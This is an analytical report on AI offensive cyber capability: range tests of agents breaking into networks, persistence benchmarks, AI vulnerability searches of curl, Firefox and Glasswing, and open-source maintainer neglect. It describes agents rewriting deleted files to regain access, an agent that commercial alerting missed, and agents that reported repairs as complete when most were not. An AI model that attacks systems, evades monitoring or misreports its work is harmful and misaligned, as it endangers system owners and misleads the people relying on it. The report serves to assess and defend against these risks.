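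The antivirus software deleted some of the models' files, but the models rewrote them and quickly got back in. They were much worse at staying hidden, repeatedly setting off the traps and leaving warnings in the logs. A company whose staff read those warnings would have had a good chance of catching the models, but the same mistakes would not hurt an attacker where nobody reads the logs. The overall scores combine networks with and without defences, so they don't measure the effect of the defences separately.

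An attacker who gets into a computer may still lose access when the owner restarts it or cancels a password. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents given limited access to computers could keep it through such disruptions. With three tries at each of 203 tasks, the agents succeeded on 27.6 to 44.8 per cent, depending on the model and the software around it.

The agents' success rates fell to between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent on 128 tasks with security controls switched on. The controls were ordinary ones, such as requiring a valid signature before a program can run. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, because Chen and colleagues left out tasks that have no standard defence. Even so, the result suggests that good security settings can still help after a break-in. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol but neither of the models that beat Zero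 Energy.

### A search of AISI's own cloud

The tests described so far used networks that researchers built for testing. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the institute's own research platform, which was built for real work. AISI used a separate copy of the platform with the same defences as the live version but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access.

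They found several serious flaws that AISI had not known about. The most striking let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data by combining five steps. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers, who have since fixed it, thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system recognised some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual. The exercise tested detection rather than response, so it doesn't show whether a security team would have removed the agent in time. It also skipped the initial break-in, in which an outside attacker would have had to obtain a researcher's access.

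The whole project used under £1,000 in tokens, but that figure understates the cost because it excludes the engineers' time. Models produced the most reports of severe flaws when they only read the source code, but many of these reports were exaggerated or described flaws that were harmless in practice or already dealt with elsewhere. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which reports described real problems. A small firm that can afford the tokens may have nobody who can do this.

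### Whether repairs hold

AI could harden weak targets by repairing their software, if the repairs work. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents on both exploiting and fixing the same flaws. They used 209 publicly disclosed memory-handling flaws and five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions for a model to copy.

On the disclosed flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in more repairs (175) than attacks (161), but the difference was small enough to be chance. An attack counted as a success if it reproduced the flaw's visible effects, which is much easier than taking over a company's network.

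In the nonpublic environments, attacks and repairs each received a score from 0 to 1. Repair scored higher in two environments, with 0.50 against 0.33 and 0.38 against 0.32. Attack scored higher in the other three, and repair scored zero in two of those. The two scores measure different things, because a repair also had to keep the program working. Heldt and colleagues chose the environments to suit their own expertise, so the results don't show how often attack would score higher in software generally.

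Stopping one exploit did not always make the software safe. In 92 of 524 test intervals (18 per cent), the original exploit no longer worked but at least one other did. In some of these intervals the defender was still making repairs, so the rate for finished repairs could be lower.

A harsher experiment let the attacker read each repair and try to get around it, and the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates the attacker's ability, because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and the rounds built on one another. But the setup is realistic in one respect, since publishing an open-source fix shows attackers what changed.

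The agents' reports of success were also unreliable. In the nonpublic environments, 9 of the 12 repairs that an agent reported as complete did not earn full marks. A well-staffed project can test each proposed fix with further attacks before releasing it, but an unpaid maintainer who relies on the agent's report will release some incomplete fixes.

### People working with AI

These tests measure what AI systems do on their own, not the uplift they give to human attackers. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure that uplift in the experiment by Aguirre and colleagues described earlier. Participants attempted three complete attacks, which covered computer networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Those with AI had access to models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

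AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage. Among those who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and people with technical backgrounds were 1.4 times as fast, but neither speedup was statistically significant.

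Aguirre and colleagues' sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 30 per cent of those without it finished the easiest exercise. The 18-point gain they observed would then have a margin of error of about 21 points. The result would be compatible with anything from no benefit to AI more than doubling the number who finish.

Participants in the RAND experiment had to direct the AI and understand its answers, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy without human help. A novice with unrestricted access to that model would gain nearly all of its capabilities, while experts who could already break into such a network would mainly save time and money. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Repeating the RAND experiment with 2026 models would be the obvious way to measure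 this.

### From test results to real targets

Even perfect tests would supply only part of an estimate. The average success rate of real attacks is

$$\bar{p} = \sum_c s_c\, p_c$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the success rate against target class *c* and *s<sub>c</sub>* is the share of attacks aimed at that class. Tests can help with the first quantity but not the second.

Suppose a model succeeds in 90 per cent of attacks on weak networks and 10 per cent of attacks on defended ones. If 80 per cent of companies have weak networks and attackers pick at random, 74 per cent of attacks succeed. If only 20 per cent of companies have weak networks, 26 per cent succeed. But in either case, attackers who can recognise weak companies will succeed 90 per cent of the time, and a spy who needs to break into one particular defended company will succeed 10 per cent of the time.

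In a cyber range, the agent has one target and cannot switch to another, so it keeps going until it succeeds or the session ends. In the technology company test, the defender tripled the length of the attack and still lost. A criminal looking for money might well have left after five hours to try another firm, and the same defence would then have worked. Delay helps less against a state that wants that particular company's secrets and can wait.

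The results also imply a larger increase in risk for some targets than for others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to Zero Energy with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which describes AI progress as changing the risk calculus "for all organisations". For a company with a network like The Last Ones, much of that change had already happened in April, when Mythos Preview showed that a model could break in unaided. Zero Energy matters most to organisations that had invested in hardening and expected it to keep such models out.

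### How far open-weight models trail

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of the models it tested on Zero Energy. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, and the developers can monitor and ban people who misuse them. These protections don't reliably apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. Who can attack a hardened network therefore depends partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the models AISI tested.

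In a summer 2026 comparison, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

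The gap in ability can grow even as the lag shortens, because the leading models have also been improving faster. The doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks replaced AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months. At the older rate, a lag of eight months means open-weight models can handle tasks half as long as the leaders can, while at the newer rate, a lag of five and a half months means tasks 44 per cent as long.

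Open-weight models can be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, the range attempt that cost $85 would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. An attacker with many weak targets might prefer the cheaper model even if it fails more often.

If the lag stayed between four and seven months, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match the models that beat Zero Energy by about July 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce jumps as large as Mythos Preview's. Some attackers don't need to wait for open-weight models to catch up, because illegal resellers offer access to models that attackers could not download. The NCSC, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven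 attacks* (Martin, 2026), links the falling cost of attacks to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

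## AI searches for flaws in audited and unaudited code

Researchers have used AI to find flaws in both unaudited and heavily audited code. They found flaws in obscure browser extensions for about $14 each, and they found hundreds in Firefox, which security experts have examined for decades. Audited code ought to contain fewer flaws, so AI search should add more risk to neglected software than to audited infrastructure. But the Firefox results show that even code reviewed for decades can contain many flaws that AI can find.

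### Browser extensions with few users

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking. Carlini and colleagues had a language model search 200 extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19. The search cost $270, or $1.35 per extension. Only one developer replied to the researchers.

Nearly two thirds of the warnings were false, which matters less to an attacker than to a defender. Carlini and colleagues point out that when a model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attack fails and the attacker can move on to the next warning. A developer who wants a safe program has to check every warning.

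The model dated from 2025, and models have improved since. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. A current model would probably find flaws in the extensions that the older one missed, so 19 is best treated as a minimum.

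The rate of one vulnerable extension in ten doesn't measure how much the lack of review contributed. Extensions also differ from famous programs in size, purpose and programming language, and their authors may have less experience.

### One flaw in curl

The data-transfer tool curl is close to the opposite extreme. It has more than 20 billion installations, and its developers have written and rewritten each of its 176,000 lines about four times on average. Outside experts have audited it repeatedly. In less than a year up to May 2026, AI tools from several companies also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes.

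That month, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to search curl and sent the results to Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent hours checking them and agreed with one, which it rated as low severity. Three others described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and almost all were real.

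Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it was much better than the tools he already used. But he thought all modern models were good at finding flaws, and he warned that any project that hadn't yet used them would probably find a huge number.

The result seems to support the idea that auditing works, but it comes from only one search. Earlier AI tools had also removed many of the easier flaws, so Mythos was searching code that both people and AI had already cleaned up.

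### Later searches of curl

AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, describes a wave of research into curl after Stenberg's post. The next curl release, in June, came with 18 CVEs, the most for any release until then, and AISLE had found six of them. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* newsletter of 12 June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits also spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models.

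A much larger set of findings came in October. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE's engineers had searched curl with their tools for about a year, and that their work had produced 35 published CVEs. A single audit accounted for 24 of these. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches important open-source projects, followed in November.

| Search of curl in 2026 | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
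|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 by 12 June |
| AISLE audit, October | not given | 24 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Curl's developers changed some of the code between these searches, but probably not enough to explain a jump from 1 to 24. A more likely explanation is that AISLE put in more effort, with several engineers working with its tools, whereas the May result came from one initial scan. An estimate of curl's remaining flaws based on the May result would have been far too low.

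Stenberg had counted 188 published CVEs in the project's history up to May. The June, September and October releases brought the total to about 237, a 26 per cent increase in five months, so earlier reviews had clearly missed many flaws.

Most of the new findings were minor. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, notes that they "tend to be less serious". However, curl's October release also fixed a high-severity flaw, the first since 2023. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg did not say who found it or whether they used AI. The flaw may have been in the code when Mythos searched curl in May, or someone may have introduced it afterwards.

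The number of reports rose even faster than the number of flaws. Curl was receiving three or four reports a week when Stenberg (2025) wrote *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. By June 2026 it was receiving more than one a day (Stenberg's newsletter, 5 June), and during one stretch in October it received about ten a day (24 October issue).

Early in this period, many AI-written reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. They were one reason the project stopped paying for reports in February 2026. By October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) described AI-assisted reports as typically accurate but far too long. Accurate reports take more of the team's time than false ones, because someone has to work out whether each problem endangers users.

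### Bugs and vulnerabilities

The number of flaws among the 45 reports from OSS Scanner depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. OSS Scanner sends reports to projects that sign up, without a person checking them first. An early count by VulnCheck covered 34 of the curl reports. The project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet decided on nine.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the verdicts on all 45 reports. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

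Of the scanner's 45 reports, 11 per cent identified vulnerabilities and 91 per cent identified real bugs of any kind, including the vulnerabilities. The lower figure is more useful for estimating risk because an attacker gains nothing from most ordinary bugs. Many of the ordinary bugs in these reports had also never caused problems for users.

The curl team has also been gradually raising its own standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and now dismisses more problems that are very unlikely to arise in practice. Some of November's 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring. The higher standard makes later searches of curl look less productive than earlier ones, even if they find equally serious problems.

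### Firefox, OpenBSD and wolfSSL

AI has found more serious flaws in other heavily reviewed projects. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search of the Firefox browser in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

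Mozilla then fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had just searched much of the same code, so the increase shows that one search may reveal little about how many flaws remain.

Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox and one in curl, but Firefox is a far larger program. If Firefox has 20 million lines, a round figure for illustration, Mythos found about 1.4 flaws per 100,000 lines of Firefox and 0.6 per 100,000 lines of curl. The rate for Firefox is then a little over twice the rate for curl.

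Even that gap could be due to chance. At Firefox's rate, a search of curl would find 2.4 flaws on average, and one or none about 31 per cent of the time. Mozilla may also have searched harder, and it applied its own rules about what to count. These two results therefore don't show that curl is the cleaner program.

The developers of the operating system OpenBSD have made code review a priority since the 1990s. Mythos Preview still found a flaw in it that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary network connections. The developers have fixed it.

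WolfSSL is an encryption library used in billions of devices, and it has a good reputation for security. Anthropic reports that Mythos found a flaw in it that allowed attackers to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a criminal could have run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The project has fixed the flaw. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists 13 public CVE records for wolfSSL.

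Anthropic had good reason to publicise its most impressive discoveries, so these cases are poor evidence of how often audited programs contain such flaws. They do show that serious flaws can survive decades of review.

### Project Glasswing's several totals

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers could use models similar to Mythos Preview. About 50 initial partners used Mythos Preview on their own code, while Anthropic searched open-source projects. The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. By July, the project as a whole had found over 100,000 flaws of all kinds, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters story.

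Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because much of that code is private. Anthropic publishes more detail about open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its disclosure dashboard for 2 November:

| Open-source findings | Number |
|---|---:|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
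| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Some findings skip the review, so the rows are not strictly successive stages. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, and the other 1,862 went through the outside firms first. The firms had confirmed thousands more findings that had not yet been sent to maintainers.

Maintainers had fixed 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, but under 2 per cent of all candidates. The smaller figure is a misleading measure of their work because nobody had told them about most of the candidates. It better reflects the whole system, in which AI produces possible flaws much faster than people can check them.

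Maintainers have fixed a growing share of the reported flaws. When the dashboard opened in May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6 per cent, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Many of the November reports were recent, so more fixes should follow.

### Why one count has 217 fixes and another 629

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes for the same date, 217, and calls Glasswing's record "a staggering failure". The count comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings. Each entry starts as a coded fingerprint, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the details. Anthropic names the affected software project only when the period for keeping the flaw private ends.

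The two counts probably differ because the ledger lags behind the repairs. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, even without an announcement. The ledger seems to mark a flaw as fixed only after Anthropic has made it public. Anthropic does not say this explicitly, but Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, suggests it. Patrick Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's analyses, found 202 fixed entries in September and could identify the projects they belonged to, which he could not have done if any of those flaws had not been made public.

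Garrity noticed the same gap at that time, when the dashboard had 421 fixes. He suspected poor record-keeping, which may partly explain it. But the trend depends heavily on the source. From September to November, the ledger gained 15 fixes, while the dashboard gained 208. The better figure for how many reported flaws have a fix is 629 out of 5,087. Neither count shows whether users have installed the fixes.

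VulnCheck also notes that more than 1,600 ledger entries are marked as duplicates, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are therefore a reason to doubt the total of 37,966, which may still contain many repeats.

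Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that others find the same flaws. An attacker with a similar model could presumably also find some of the flaws that are still unpatched, and would not report them.

Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings as valid. The outside firms count any real bug as valid, including those that maintainers will never fix because they pose no practical threat. VulnCheck doubts the figure because curl rejected many findings, but by a similar standard, 91 per cent of the OSS Scanner reports on curl were valid. The two figures are fairly close, although neither measures how many findings are dangerous.

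The 94.2 per cent also may not apply to all 37,966 candidates. The firms review the findings that look most serious first, so the rest may contain more false alarms.

Claude's severity ratings need the same caution. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. A count of serious flaws based on the model's ratings could be nearly double one based on the maintainers' ratings.

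### Two exploited flaws out of 442

By November VulnCheck had identified 442 CVEs found through Anthropic's work, including some missing from Anthropic's ledger. Attackers were known to have used two of them. One was in a program for running websites and let people without an account read the site's database.

Two out of 442 is 0.45 per cent, compared with VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4 per cent for all flaws published in 2026. At that rate, there would have been about six. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large about one time in 20, so attackers may have been less interested in these flaws than in others.

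VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence against the claim that Mythos is dangerous. This evidence is weak because Anthropic told the maintainers about these flaws before telling the public. If the maintainers fixed them and users installed the fixes, attackers had little opportunity to exploit them, even if the flaws were dangerous.

The 442 also leave out flaws that remain private, which an attacker would most want. Many of the published flaws are recent, and investigators may not yet have noticed attacks that use them. The model's danger depends on what attackers could do if they ran the search themselves and kept the results, and counting attacks on flaws that defenders found first can't measure that.

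### Which projects get searched

Anthropic chose more than 1,000 open-source projects for its early searches because much of the internet relies on them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) sets similar conditions for its free service. A project should be established, important, and already able to keep up with reports of serious flaws. A package whose only maintainer has left would fail the last condition.

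These rules make sense, since sending 45 reports to an abandoned project would achieve nothing. But they direct most of the attention to well-run projects, and published counts of AI-discovered flaws reflect this. If a famous library has 13 new CVEs and a neglected one has none, the most likely reason is that nobody searched the neglected one.

Checking the results of an AI search costs more than running it. In his October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI search of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the search. An attacker spends much less on checking, because one working flaw may be enough and the other findings can be ignored.

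GitHub and Microsoft tried to spare maintainers this work in a pilot covering six projects, where they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 became a report. The filtering may have removed repeats and trivial bugs as well as false findings, so raw counts are a very poor way to compare the number of flaws in different programs.

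### Whether auditing predicts fewer remaining flaws

The number of flaws that a search finds depends on how many there are and on what share of them the search can detect:

$$F = N \times q$$

The number of flaws found is the number present multiplied by the share detected. Suppose an audited program has 20 flaws per 100,000 lines and an unaudited one has 100. A team of engineers spends months on the audited program and finds half of its flaws, or 10 per 100,000 lines. Someone runs a quick scan of the unaudited program and finds 5 per cent of its flaws, or 5 per 100,000 lines. The audited program appears to have twice as many flaws as the unaudited one, although it has a fifth as many.

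In published results for curl alone, *F* went from 1 to 24, though *N* can't have changed much. A difference in effort can therefore hide even a large benefit from auditing.

A fair comparison would use programs that are similar in language, purpose and exposure to attackers, and differ mainly in how much review they have had. The same AI system would search each program with the same budget per line. People who did not know which programs had been audited would then judge the findings, using one definition of a vulnerability and one severity scale. The result would be the number of confirmed flaws per 100,000 lines at each severity level.

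Searching each program twice, separately, would help to estimate how many flaws both searches missed. If one search finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 appear in both, then the second search found a quarter of the flaws that the first one did. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, there are about 60 in total, of which about 30 remain undiscovered. This estimate would be too low if both searches tended to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when they use similar models.

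The closest thing to such a comparison comes from within curl. In May, Mythos found no flaws in the most thoroughly reviewed parts, such as the code that reads web addresses, and no memory-handling flaws anywhere. The same model searched the well-reviewed and less-reviewed parts, and the same team judged the results. But the report had noted that flaws were unlikely in the well-reviewed parts, so the model may not have searched them as hard. There was also only one confirmed vulnerability in the whole program, so its location could easily be luck.

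Auditing probably reduces the number of serious flaws that are easy to find. Curl's recent record is consistent with this, since only one of dozens of newly discovered flaws was of high severity. The evidence does not show that audited code has few flaws left, and it is not yet sound enough to quantify the difference between audited and unaudited code.

Curl's maintainers and the browser extension developers differed more clearly in how they responded to the discoveries. Curl's maintainers released their October version a few weeks early to fix the serious flaw, and fixed 21 others at the same time. Only one of the developers behind the 19 vulnerable extensions replied.

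## Where neglect lies in package ecosystems

Published AI searches for vulnerabilities have covered only a small fraction of open-source packages. To find neglected packages, researchers have relied on public records of which packages depend on which, when each last changed and who may publish new versions. These records cover millions of packages but are only indirect evidence of their security.

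### How one installation brings in many packages

A package registry hosts reusable code that anyone can download. The best known are npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven for Java. Publishing on npm takes only an account and one command. The registry did not systematically check new code when *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) examined it.

Someone who installs a package also receives its dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. Each package lists its direct dependencies, giving either an exact version or a range of acceptable ones. With a range, two people who install the same package a week apart may get different code. Developers can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency, but then a security fix doesn't reach the program until someone updates the file.

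Zimmermann and colleagues analysed npm's records up to April 2018, when it held 676,539 packages. The average package directly required only 2.8 others, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, because most dependencies were indirect. JavaScript also did not isolate packages from each other, so even a small third-party package could have the same access to files and the network as the rest of the program.

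Other languages rely less on tiny packages than JavaScript does. A popular JavaScript framework for building websites brought in 47 other packages, while the core of a popular Java framework brought in ten. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) reports that a fifth of npm packages had more than 100 direct and indirect dependencies, while the top fifth of packages on Python's PyPI had more than ten. Figures from npm therefore probably overstate the problem for programs in Java or Python.

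### A few packages reach most of the others

Most packages have very few others that depend on them. In 2018, only about 24,500 npm packages, or 3.6 per cent, had at least ten direct or indirect dependents, but the top five each had more than 130,000. Control was also concentrated, with 391 maintainer accounts each able to affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 accounts together able to affect over half of npm.

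More recent data also show that many packages have no dependents. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) started with 2.1 million npm packages, three times as many as in 2018. Of the 1,159,891 that had both a public GitHub repository and at least one dependency, only 23 per cent had another npm package depending on them. Neglect of the other 77 per cent can't affect other npm packages, although companies may still use some of that 77 per cent directly.

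This concentration makes auditing more practical than the size of npm suggests. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting the 300 most influential packages would halve the number of unvetted packages in an average installation, and that vetting 1,500 would cut it tenfold. Reviewers would have to keep vetting new releases, and one release of each of the 400 most popular packages would contain over 100,000 changed lines. That is less code than curl contains, so an AI system could search it with little compute, but people would still have to check the results.

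Links between packages don't show which ones companies run. To find out, the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Lab for Innovation Science identified more than 1,000 of the most widely deployed application libraries in Census II (2022). The list shows where a flaw could do widespread damage, but a heavily used library may be neglected or very well maintained.

### How many packages are abandoned

Estimates of abandonment vary widely because researchers define it differently. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* counts about 61 per cent of npm packages and 57 per cent of PyPI packages as abandoned, but warns that these figures are likely to be too high. The measure doesn't separate abandoned packages from finished ones, and a small package that converts miles to kilometres may not need any changes for ten years.

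Zahan and Williams ran Scorecard, an automated tool that checks projects for good security practices, on 146,951 npm packages that other packages depend on. On its "Maintained" check, which looks for activity over about the previous three months, 86.7 per cent scored zero. This is a strict test, so many of these packages may still have a maintainer who would respond to a serious report.

Miller and colleagues studied widely used npm packages, which are more relevant to risk. *MALTA* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of these packages became abandoned within six years, citing what appears to be their study.

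| Packages studied | Test for neglect | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| About 801,000 on npm, in *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* | Abandoned or finished | 61% |
| About 130,000 on PyPI, in the same work | Abandoned or finished | 57% |
| 146,951 on npm with dependents, in Zahan and Williams | Zero on Scorecard's "Maintained" check | 86.7% |
| Widely used npm packages, cited in *MALTA* | Became abandoned within six years | 15% |

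The 15 per cent figure is the most useful of these for estimating how often a program loses support for an important dependency. If the rate is steady, it means that maintainers abandon about 2.7 per cent of widely used packages each year. Zahan and Williams quote an average of 180 components for smaller applications. If those components were all typical of the packages in Miller's study, such an application would lose support for nearly five of them a year.

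Studies of whole programs produce more alarming percentages. Black Duck (2026), a company that sells software security tools, examined 947 commercial codebases and found that 93 per cent contained components with no development activity in two years. But a program needs only one such component to count. If a program has 180 components and each has an independent 1.5 per cent chance of being inactive, the chance that at least one is inactive is

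$$1 - 0.985^{180} \approx 0.93$$

So the 93 per cent figure doesn't show that most components are neglected, or what share of them are inactive. That share could be much higher than 1.5 per cent, especially if inactive components cluster in older programs.

### What users do about abandonment

*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) summarises Miller and colleagues' finding that package abandonment directly exposed hundreds of thousands of projects, most of which never removed or replaced the abandoned package. Projects were more likely to do so if they generally managed their dependencies well or if the maintainer had publicly announced the end of support.

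Many maintainers leave without announcing it. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) looks for an earlier warning sign, on the premise that releases may slow before they stop.

Companies may not know what software they depend on. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu describes scanning companies' software to work out which maintainers they should pay. The records had many gaps, partly because some programs include precompiled code that no dependency list mentions. Even a complete list of components wouldn't show whether anyone maintains them, as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

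### Important projects with one or two people

Zimmermann and colleagues found that the 5,000 most popular npm packages had an average of 2.83 maintainers each, compared with 1.35 for packages in general. These figures count accounts that can publish a release, some of which may belong to people who stopped contributing years ago.

*Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* tested whether popular packages are less likely to be abandoned and found no support for the idea, though it had few highly popular packages to examine. Some abandoned packages had hundreds of thousands of downloads. The figures of 15 per cent for widely used packages and 61 per cent for npm as a whole come from two studies that used different definitions and periods, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of popularity.

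An informal count of who wrote the changes to 23 core open-source projects found that 11 relied on one or two people (Linux Stans, *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects*, 2026). Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reports that nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two low-paid maintainers. This may be the same count, since 11 of 23 is 48 per cent, so I would not treat it as independent confirmation. A sample of 23 famous projects is also not enough to estimate the share among the thousands of packages that matter.

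A project with one main contributor isn't necessarily neglected. sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet* describes a data file used by about four billion phones. One volunteer made 218 of the 251 changes to it in the past year, and another made 28. The file is well maintained, but it could quickly become neglected if those two people stopped work, and a count of recent changes would not predict that.

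### Maintainers' time and money

Funding is uneven. The Linux Foundation received about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, received about $2.4 million. These are totals for organisations that support many projects, and an independent package may receive nothing.

Miricioiu helps run a scheme that asks each company to pay maintainers $2,000 a year per developer it employs. The scheme has raised $7.2 million in about two years, which is what companies with a total of about 1,800 developers would pay over that time at the requested rate.

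AI has increased the work at large projects most. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, 59 per cent of maintainers reported growing numbers of contributions, as did 69 per cent of those at large projects (*New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*). Maintainers judged 25 per cent of proposed code changes to be low quality, and 31 per cent at large projects. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that burnout is now the main worry about AI-assisted work at large projects, while code quality is the greater worry at smaller ones.

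Security reports have increased even faster. Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's team rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws to the Linux private security list.

This extra work affects the projects that people already watch. A forgotten package receives few reports, so its maintainer isn't overloaded, but its flaws may go unfixed. If burnout drives people away from the large projects, some infrastructure that is now audited could become neglected too.

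New help is also going to important software first. Poireault counts at least five industry efforts announced within about two months in 2026. One of them, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, concentrates on packages that Red Hat's business customers use. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot mentioned earlier covered six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). These efforts will do little for the rest of a registry that holds over two million packages.

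### AI tools that add dependencies

The amount of code that needs maintenance is also growing. In summer 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Abby Kearns, whose company ActiveState helped sponsor the survey, reports the results in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Sixty per cent of respondents said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside dependencies in their code, while only 16 per cent said the tools had reduced it. Teams reviewed transitive dependencies only about half the time.

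Of the practitioners surveyed, 83 per cent were concerned about the maintenance that frequent updates require, but 44 per cent felt prepared for it. Only 30 per cent of teams had a dedicated security team or role for AI threats. Teams that did were more likely to fix most new alerts right away (43 per cent, compared with 23 per cent of the others), though they may also have had more money and staff.

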